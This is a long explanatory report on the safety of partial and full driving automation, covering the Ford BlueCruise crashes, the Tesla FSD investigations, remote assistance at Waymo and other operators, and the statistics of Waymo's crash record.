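On 24 February a Ford travelling at about 75 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a freeway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed its driver. The road was lit, and the Honda was in view for the last 400 metres, or about 12 seconds. The driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around it. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station, and the camera recorded where he looked:

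| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

The software classified him as attentive throughout these five seconds. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for five seconds straight, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. In the last half minute, he looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in total and received two warnings, both before these five seconds. By the time he glanced up 3.6 seconds before impact, a driver with a typical response time of 1.5 seconds could no longer have stopped, but could still have slowed down or changed lanes.

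He also had little reason to expect a stopped car late in the evening on a fairly empty freeway. The NTSB cites laboratory studies of how expectation affects what people notice in short clips of driving. People could detect a hazard in under half a second when half the clips contained one, but they missed obvious hazards in 57 percent of trials when only 1 percent of clips did.

The second crash happened on 3 March in roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Ford travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone hit two stopped cars and killed both their drivers. The camera recorded the Ford driver as looking ahead for the five seconds before the crash, but an image shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car, the software classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

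This crash is weaker evidence about automation, because the NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, and drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without automation. Ford is easier to fault for the speed, because BlueCruise let her travel 27 mph over the limit even though the car had a system that could have restricted its speed.

Ford told investigators that the cars had not braked because, above 65 mph, their cruise control is designed to ignore vehicles that the sensors have never detected moving. The sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily could cause a rear-end crash. Emergency braking was on in both cars, but Ford would not expect it to recognise a stationary vehicle at such speeds in the dark.

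This is the trade-off between misses and false alarms that Sheridan and Parasuraman described. Ford accepted more misses and relied on the driver to catch them. That would be reasonable if drivers were watching and knew what the car would not respond to, but the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit. An owner would have seen the car slow behind moving traffic many times, and could easily have expected it to slow for a stopped car too.

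According to Particle News' *NTSB faults driver overreliance and Ford BlueCruise lapses*, Ford responded that no quality defects had been found in BlueCruise, and NHTSA will review the findings. Ford's response does not answer NTSB's main criticism, which is about the design, because a system can work as designed and still let a driver look away for too long.

### Can a camera keep drivers attentive?

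Older systems judged attention by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. In the 2016 crash at Williston, Florida, the first fatal Autopilot crash that NTSB investigated, Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. A camera provides much better evidence, but its usefulness depends on when the software issues a warning. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter rules for a top rating than Ford's system followed:

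| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short glances away | Not counted | Warning after 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the timer | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds, for repeated glances |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver would probably have received another warning before the crash if the rule on repeated glances had applied. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The United States has no such requirement, and the NTSB has asked NHTSA to introduce one. The NTSB has also asked Ford to count repeated glances and to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use.

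Better warnings would help distracted drivers, but the drivers in Victor's experiment were already looking at the obstacle. Frequent warnings can also become routine. In a study of everyday driving cited by the NTSB, drivers whose systems required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

Another approach is to make drivers feel that they still need to help steer. In some Level 2 systems, the driver and the car steer together, and the car holds its lane less precisely. Research cited by the NTSB found that this kept drivers more engaged, although it sacrifices some of the smooth steering that buyers pay for.

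de Winter and colleagues at Delft University of Technology went further and reversed the roles. In a simulator with 91 participants, some people supervised an automated car. Others drove themselves while a camera tracked their eyes, and the computer took control only as a backup for distracted drivers. This avoids asking a person to watch a machine for rare failures, because the machine watches the person instead.

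### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also drives on city streets, but it is still a Level 2 system. NHTSA has two broad investigations into it. One, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and examines traffic violations such as running red lights. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that the agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries. In six crashes, the car had entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle.

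The other investigation concerns whether the cars detect when glare, dust or something else in the air is obscuring their cameras, and warn the driver. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars after nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). An engineering analysis is usually the last stage before the agency decides whether to seek a recall.

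In September 2026, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi urged the government to act after NBC News found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái* reports his complaint that owners can defeat the driver-monitoring camera by wearing sunglasses or covering it with a folded banknote. He also objected to a message in some cars that tells drowsy drivers to stay focused while using FSD, because tired people might take it as advice to switch the system on. Tesla says that Autopilot and FSD are not self-driving systems and that the driver must remain actively in control.

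On 13 October a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not confirmed FSD was active.

A driver's statement is weak evidence until investigators have checked the car's data. In July, NTSB investigators confirmed that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). This makes the software a less likely cause, but the design may still be at fault, since many Autopilot drivers seem to have overridden the steering by accident.

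### Does partial automation reduce crashes?

Crash investigations can show how supervision fails, but finding out whether partial automation causes more crashes than it prevents requires comparing similar cars with and without it. In 2024, IIHS compared Nissans from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017 that had partial automation with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. According to NTSB, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates once the researchers had allowed for differences such as headlights. IIHS concluded that these systems are mainly a convenience. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, found no clear additional benefit in insurance claims either.

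These results cover older systems from two makers, and they compare cars with and without the system, whether or not the driver was using it. If owners used the system for a tenth of their driving and it halved their crashes while on, their overall crash rate would fall by only about 5 percent, which is hard to detect. If it doubled crashes while on, the overall rate would rise by 10 percent, which is not easy to detect either. The evidence is therefore stronger against a large overall benefit than against a small benefit or a small harm.

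Tesla argues that Autopilot reduces accidents if people use it properly, and Electrek wrote that the data appeared to confirm this. NHTSA had estimated in 2017 that Tesla's crash rate fell by about 40 percent after the company introduced automatic steering. Two years later, the consultancy Quality Control Systems obtained the data and found that mileage figures were missing for most of the cars. Among the cars with complete records, the crash rate had gone up.

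Tesla also publishes its own crash rates, but these mostly count crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar device. NHTSA says that only 18 percent of police-reported crashes set off airbags, and that Tesla does not learn of every severe crash. The company's argument also depends on people using Autopilot properly, but many drivers who crashed had satisfied Tesla's own checks.

The number of crashes each company reports is no better for comparison. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85 percent of the total. Most makers reported fewer than 32. But Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. The NTSB concludes that the national database probably misses many crashes.

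Several studies reviewed by the NTSB found that drivers use their phones and screens more and look away from the road for longer when the car steers itself. In an IIHS survey of owners of three makes, the share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12 to 52 percent, depending on the make. A system may therefore prevent some crashes by keeping the car in its lane and cause others by making its driver less careful, which would be consistent with the lack of a clear overall benefit.

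### Should companies skip the middle levels?

Some companies decided not to sell cars that depend on a supervising driver. In 2013 Google let employees try a system that drove on freeways, and filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. It dropped that product to work on driverless cars, a project that became Waymo. Ford announced in 2016 that it would go straight to Level 4, with cars in service by 2021. It later abandoned that plan. It now sells BlueCruise, which a driver must supervise, and intends to offer a Level 3 system in 2028.

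The evidence from partial automation supports Google's doubts about Level 2, but it is less relevant to Level 3, where the driver does not have to keep watch.

Poor supervision does not show that a car is safer without a supervisor. In Victor's experiment, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the crash that the automation would otherwise have caused. If drivers on real roads did equally well, a car with nobody to intervene would have to make such mistakes about 3.6 times less often to crash no more often. Removing the driver from the Ford in San Antonio would not have stopped it from hitting the Honda. Companies that want to remove the driver need better sensors and software, and have to show that these work without a driver's help.

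The same evidence could also support less automation. If people are better at driving than at supervising, a carmaker could leave the steering to them and have the car intervene only when a crash is close. Automatic emergency braking already does this, and cars with it ran into the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without it. Nobody has shown a comparable benefit from adding automatic steering that the driver must supervise.

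Even a company that skips Level 2 relies on people to supervise its cars while it develops them. Uber's safety driver in Tempe was supervising a prototype that Uber intended to run without a driver. The specialists behind the wheel in Waymo's freeway tests face the same long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.

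## Can remote staff supply the judgement a driverless car lacks?

Companies that remove the driver from a car still employ people to help it. When the software meets something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure, the car can slow down or stop and send a question to someone in an office. Unlike a Level 2 driver, that person does not have to watch for rare failures, and usually has time to think because the car is stopped or moving slowly. This arrangement comes closer than any other in use to Mary Cummings's advice that people should do more where the situation is unclear.

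### Advice and control

In remote assistance, a person answers a query from the car or suggests a path, and the software drives. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates over a network.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff cannot steer or brake a truck, and that the truck follows a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. Motional described a typical exchange:

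1. The car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point and stops.
2. It sends information about the scene to a remote agent, together with a proposed plan.
3. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked area.
4. The software checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it detects no danger.

Waymo gave Markey an example of the last step, in which a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

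*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compiles the companies' answers. The table lists one-way delays in milliseconds.

| Company | Can staff drive the vehicle? | Network delay | Where staff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 | Michigan |
| Motional | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back | Nevada |
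| Nuro | No | 200 | United States |
| Tesla | Yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
| Waymo | No, but they can prompt a stopped car forward at 2 mph | 150 in the US, 250 abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 | United States |

Waymo's 2 mph tool is for moving a stopped car from a fast road to the shoulder, and the company says nobody has used it outside training. Tesla lets its staff drive a car remotely when everything else has failed, so that the car isn't stuck in a bad place until someone arrives.

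A remote driver sees the road after a delay, and the driver's commands reach the car after another. For Waymo's American agents, the two delays total about 0.3 seconds. Suppose such an agent could brake the car, was already watching when the dark object appeared two seconds ahead at 65 mph, and took 1.5 seconds to respond. The car would start braking after 1.8 seconds and hit the object at about 62 mph. In reality, the agent would not have been watching. Waymo says that its agents take "a matter of seconds" on average to answer a car's request for help, and that these requests are not intended for avoiding collisions.

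Markey's office says a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, citing a 2019 study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues. The danger must depend on speed, since a car covers nearly 9 metres in that time at 65 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph. A low speed limit for remote driving, like Tesla's, is therefore sensible.

The senator's report also treats these delays as a risk in remote assistance, though it acknowledges that no research has established what delay would make assistance dangerous. If a car is standing still and the agent needs several seconds to understand the scene, another fifth of a second hardly matters. The agent's thinking time and the wait for a free agent matter much more.

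In the collision with the girl in Santa Monica, the car braked by itself, and remote staff helped afterwards. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo told Markey that its agents receive a request to confirm a collision within about a tenth of a second, but that the car is designed to pull over whether or not they answer. The Cruise crash in San Francisco makes pulling over a questionable default after a collision with a pedestrian. A person looking at the camera images in that crash might have seen the woman's legs.

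### Who answers, and from where?

Waymo reported in *Advice, not control* (2026) that it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the emergency services.

The overseas staff have drawn the most political attention. *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (Axios, 2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, disclosed their location at a Senate hearing in February. Less than two weeks later, Representative Buddy Carter asked the Transportation Department to investigate (Carter, 2026). Markey's office objects that agents abroad hold foreign rather than American driving licences, and that foreign law may govern their work. Waymo replies that it trains them on local road rules, retrains all agents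 every six months and closely monitors their performance.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it was not material to judging the software, because the car resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an agent answers. A car may even send a request when it could confidently proceed. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 percent now. This suggests that the software has become better at getting round obstacles, but the percentages do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

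Waymo is right that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of how well its cars drive. A car might often request help in situations it could handle, or never request help because its software underestimates its uncertainty. But the count is essential for working out how many agents a fleet needs and how badly the fleet would be affected if they were all busy.

Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA that remote staff are an important redundancy but can introduce new risks without proper oversight. His office (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) promised legislation on remote staff's location, qualifications and network delay, and on what companies must report. No federal standard covers their work, but Automotive Fleet reports that new California rules set licensing, permit and training requirements for them.

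### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight, and the weather was clear. The street has two lanes in each direction and no central barrier, so Texas law required traffic on both sides to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo passing a school bus that was loading students. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the bus's side of the road. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by in the lane beside the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo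 then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

Conditions for remote assistance were nearly ideal. The car had stopped in time, its software had identified the right question, and the agent had no need to hurry. Yet the agent's answer led the car to commit a traffic violation beside children. This happened about a month after Waymo had recalled its cars to correct their behaviour around school buses.

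The NTSB has not determined why the agent answered no, so the explanations here are guesses. The bus may have been hard to make out in the images, or an image may have been taken between flashes of its lights. Four cars had just driven past as though the bus were not loading, which may have misled the agent. The question also combined two others (is it a school bus, and are its signals active?), and the software would have received the same "No" whichever one the agent meant. Waymo measures its agents on speed as well as accuracy, which could encourage quick answers.

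Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American licence and whether the images were out of date. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. The agent was already working in Michigan, so moving all of Waymo's agents to the United States would not have prevented it. The stop arms were still out when the car moved off, so images a fraction of a second old should have shown them.

The companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice is also limited. It covers advice that would cause a collision the car can foresee, but not a wrong answer about what a sign or signal means. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there. In Austin, the software requested help because it was uncertain about the signals, and the road ahead was clear, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer.

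A safer rule would make it harder for a person to make the car less cautious than to make it more cautious. The car could stay where it was until the stop arms folded away, or until two agents had independently said that it could go. If one agent wrongly clears the car to go once in 100 times, two would both do so once in 10,000 times, provided their mistakes are independent. They might not be, since both agents would be looking at the same images. The car would sometimes wait unnecessarily behind parked buses, but this is a small drawback compared with the risk of hitting a child.

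The incident doesn't show that a human driver would have done better, because the other five vehicles that passed the bus were ordinary passenger vehicles whose drivers could presumably see it directly. The Waymo's decision to stop was the best one made on East Oltorf Street that morning.

### A power cut in San Francisco

The San Francisco power cut that left Waymo's cars waiting for answers began on 20 December 2025 with a fire at a substation, and affected nearly a third of the city. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car may also ask a person to confirm that it can go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but this time they created a backlog.

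At a city hearing in March, Waymo's product director Chinmay Jain said the cars had crossed junctions without many problems early in the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The requests overloaded the system as the outage continued into the evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency* (2026) reports that Waymo gave them as the main reason the cars stopped.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, reports that the 829 Waymos operating in the affected area between noon and 11 pm made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, nearly two per car. In 96 percent of cases the car eventually drove on. Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks collected the others, 62 by the company's count.

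By Waymo's account, the human check caused much of the trouble. The software already had a suitable rule for dark signals. Philip Koopman told Fortune that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. But Waymo has not published how many of the 1,593 stops involved a car waiting for an answer. Some cars may have been stuck in traffic, and the city says it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo repeated its explanation at a state conference in January but withheld the number of stalled cars, which it disclosed later.

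A stopped car is usually safe for its passengers, but it can endanger people elsewhere. A stalled Waymo blocked an ambulance and delayed its arrival by 40 minutes. Another stood in front of the burning substation, so firefighters had to move it before more crews could get through. A third blocked a fire unit on its way to a different fire, and a stalled car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

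People trying to report these cars also had to wait. The city's emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. That evening they were already handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than usual. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, records that Waymo blamed the same surge in requests for the hotline delays. However, the hotline had also failed during a smaller emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

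Most of the companies told Markey what their vehicles do if the connection to remote staff fails. Aurora's trucks pull safely off the road, and Waymo's cars look for a suitable place to pull over. In San Francisco the connection apparently worked but the answers came late, and many cars waited in the road. Companies therefore need to decide what a car should do when an answer is slow, too.

### When everyone asks at once

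The average number of busy agents is the number of cars, multiplied by how often each one sends a request and how long an answer takes. Suppose that 3,000 cars each send two requests an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. The average number of busy agents is then

3,000 × 2 × 30 / 3,600 = 50.

The request rate and the 30 seconds are invented, since Waymo discloses neither. With 70 agents on duty, this would work very well. If requests arrive independently, only about one in 200 would have to wait, according to a standard queueing formula.

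If every car suddenly sends ten times as many requests, the company needs 500 agents. The 70 on duty can answer 140 requests a minute, but 1,000 arrive. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue eventually stops growing. If every moving car needs an answer after three minutes of driving, the fleet settles at about 420 cars moving and 2,580 standing still, for about 18 minutes each time.

A power cut in a single city can generate more requests than a company's remote agents can handle, even though it affects only part of the fleet. If 829 of the 3,000 cars sent ten times as many requests as usual, they would occupy 138 agents, and the remaining cars would occupy another 36. The company would need 174 agents, about two and a half times as many as it had.

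Seventy agents can serve 3,000 cars only because most cars do not need help at the same moment. A power cut, an earthquake or a faulty software update can leave many cars needing help at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Nuclear plants face the same problem and cannot rely only on identical pumps in one basement, because a single event could disable them all.

Better software can make the problem worse if it leads a company to keep fewer agents on duty. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen and that its staffing will change accordingly. Suppose ordinary requests halve and Waymo therefore keeps only 40 agents on duty. If the next big power cut causes as many requests as before, Waymo will need more than 12 times as many agents as it has on duty, up from about seven times.

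Employing 500 people, 450 of them only for disasters, would be expensive, and those 450 would soon be out of practice. Waymo instead changed its software so that cars receive information about regional outages and cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not give the supervisors a number. Zoox told Markey that it monitors how busy its staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary, which limits new requests but does not immediately help cars already on the road.

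Waymo's software change is sensible if the human checks rarely corrected anything. If agents often stopped cars from making mistakes, removing the checks would reduce congestion but lead to more crashes. For example, if the software alone misjudged one crossing in 100, it would make 70 mistakes in 7,000 crossings. Waymo could settle this by publishing how often the agents' answers differed from what the car would have done.

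Regulators have concentrated on getting stalled cars out of the way. From 1 July 2026, a 2024 state law requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also requires companies to direct their cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of an official order. These time limits would have helped the ambulance crew in San Francisco, but they apply to requests from the emergency services and don't cover a car waiting for remote help at a dark junction.

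### Should people do more as uncertainty grows?

Remote assistance supports part of Cummings's argument. At a blocked pick-up point, a person who understands the scene can get a car moving again, and nobody is in danger while they think. Remote assistance works when stopping is safe, there is plenty of time, and the remote agent can see or understand something that the software cannot.

In Austin there was plenty of time, but the remote agent made a worse judgement than the car, which had been cautious. A remote agent may understand school buses better than the software and still have a worse view of the bus in question. The car should therefore not treat the agent's answer as correct merely because its own software was uncertain.

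San Francisco raises a different problem for a rule that gives people more to do as uncertainty grows. The rule may work for each car but fail for the fleet, because when uncertainty is widespread, every car needs the same few people at once. A company that follows the rule needs either enough staff for the worst day or a safe action for every car that gets no answer. Stopping in the road is not good enough when hundreds of cars do it, because they could block ambulances.

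People can still contribute in such an emergency if they decide for the whole fleet. When 800 cars send the same request for the same reason, one person who knows about the power cut can answer for all of them, or order them off the streets. Waymo eventually paused its service and directed its cars to park. Because a mistake would affect every car, such a decision deserves more thought than a 30-second request allows, and preferably a plan that the company has practised with the city.

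No number of agents can help a car that takes a closed freeway for an open one, because it may never send a request.

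## How safe have driverless cars been, and what proof is enough?

The three Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes near Burlingame did not hit anyone, so a comparison of crash rates leaves those incidents out. On city streets, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. But they have repeated a few dangerous mistakes many times, and regulators have to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence.

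### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The table gives rates per million miles, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

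| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002–0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

The counts and intervals are approximate, calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rate as exact. The figure for serious injuries is based on only three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 that human drivers would have had. That difference is much too large to be luck, but a few more crashes would change the percentage noticeably.

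A fair comparison takes some work, because driverless car companies must report even light contact, while many human crashes never reach the police. Waymo constructs its human benchmark as follows:

1. It takes police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, and the miles those vehicles drove, leaving out freeways.
2. It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. A Waymo that crashes once in 100 miles is doing equally well.
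3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of them go unreported.

The reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent without the fourth step. Waymo does not make this correction for serious injuries or airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

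Waymo's own researchers developed this method. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published peer-reviewed results in 2024, covering 7.1 million miles, and in 2025, covering 56.7 million. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the 2024 paper found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The reduction is nearly the same now that the cars have driven 38 times as far.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. It had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance.

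Many of those recent cars have automatic emergency braking, so the study suggests that full automation is much safer than even a human driver with that system. But the claim numbers were small. Waymo had two injury claims, while average drivers would have had about 26.

### Is the comparison fair?

Critics often object that Waymo chooses where its cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have pointed to its reliance on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The benchmark largely addresses this objection for those roads, since it comes from people driving in the same places. However, it does not adjust for the time of day, and Waymo acknowledges that crash rates are generally higher late at night. None of the five cities gets much snow, so we can infer little from the record about how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

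Another objection is that a Waymo has no driver and sometimes no passenger, so there is often nobody in it to get hurt. Waymo answers this well by pointing out that its airbags open even when the car is empty, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by the same 82 percent. The injury figures also include people outside the car, and injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93 percent.

The choice of benchmark makes a bigger difference:

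| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between these cities than the human rate. If San Franciscans crashed only as often as people in Los Angeles, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 73 percent instead of 90. Some of the difference between the cities' human rates may come from how often people report crashes, because Waymo uses one national correction for unreported crashes. But even in Los Angeles, Waymo's cars have about two thirds fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

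The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Both points are reasonable, but the 82 percent figure still compares Waymo with everyone on the road rather than with a good driver.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, and it publishes the data other researchers need to repeat the analysis. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year, but it also put more cars on the road.

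Some of Waymo's choices in the comparison still deserve outside checking. For example, the company leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data do not count uninvolved vehicles either. If a Waymo car stopped abruptly and two cars behind it collided with each other, that crash would be left out.

Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, where human drivers would have had about 404. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, so these now make up almost half of its injury crashes. The IIHS study found that Waymos rarely run into the vehicle ahead, so in most of these crashes another driver probably hit the Waymo from behind. Faster reactions can do little to prevent such crashes, and sudden braking could contribute to them.

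### Other operators

A good safety record for Waymo's cars doesn't prove that its rivals' cars are safe, because the companies use different sensors, software and procedures. Similarly, a good result for one medicine doesn't prove that a similar one works.

No other operator has driven a comparable distance in California. All permit holders together drove 4.192 million driverless test miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash in that distance, so even a record of no such crashes could not show that the cars were safer in this respect. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* includes every company that reports crashes to NHTSA, but it compares only types of crash. It cannot show how often each company's cars crash because it lacks their mileage.

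Tesla's published crash rates mainly cover cars with a supervising driver, so they cannot show how the same software would perform alone. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, one day after its launch in Austin. The investigation does not establish that the car is unsafe, but the Cybercab has driven too little for a crash record to show whether it is safe.

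Cruise's record shows the danger of relying on an early average. In April 2023, after its first million driverless miles, the company announced that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers. Six months later, one of them dragged a woman along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's driverless permits. The average may well have been correct, but no one could have predicted from it how a car would respond to a person trapped underneath.

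### Why deaths take so many miles to count

About 1.2 people die on American roads per 100 million vehicle miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the range since 2014 at 1.1 to 1.4. Injury crashes are about 300 times as common as deaths in Waymo's benchmark, so a fleet can drive a long way without a death even if it is no safer than human drivers.

Suppose the true rate is r deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn). This chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that

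r < 3/n.

A fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.000000012 = 250 million miles without a death to show in this way that its death rate is below the national rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles. For injury crashes, it would need only about 800,000 miles without one.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, made this calculation with the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. They concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before they went into service.

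Waymo's fleet of thousands of cars has now driven 271.3 million miles in service. With no deaths in crashes involving its cars, the upper bound on its death rate would be 3 / 271.3 million, or 1.1 per 100 million miles, just below the national rate. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Counting that death raises the bound to 4.74 / 271.3 million, or about 1.75 per 100 million miles. This is above the national rate, so the test no longer shows that Waymo is safer.

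A crash that the Waymo could do nothing about should still count, because the human figures include blameless drivers too, and leaving such crashes out for only one side would bias the result. The comparison is still open to doubt, because the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, and includes rural roads and freeways. A proper benchmark would count the vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo has published one but says it has not driven far enough to use it.

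A 95 percent reduction in crashes with serious injuries makes it likely that deaths have fallen too. Reckless speeding and drunk driving are major causes of fatal crashes, and Waymo's cars do neither. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it. It remains uncertain whether the software makes rare mistakes that could kill someone without first causing many lesser injuries.

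### The same mistake in many cars

One such mistake would be to drive past a school bus while children are crossing. In autumn 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, near where students were getting off. Waymo said it had updated its software by 17 November. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin had counted 20 violations by 1 December, including at least one after the update. The Straits Times reports that one car in Austin stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the road.

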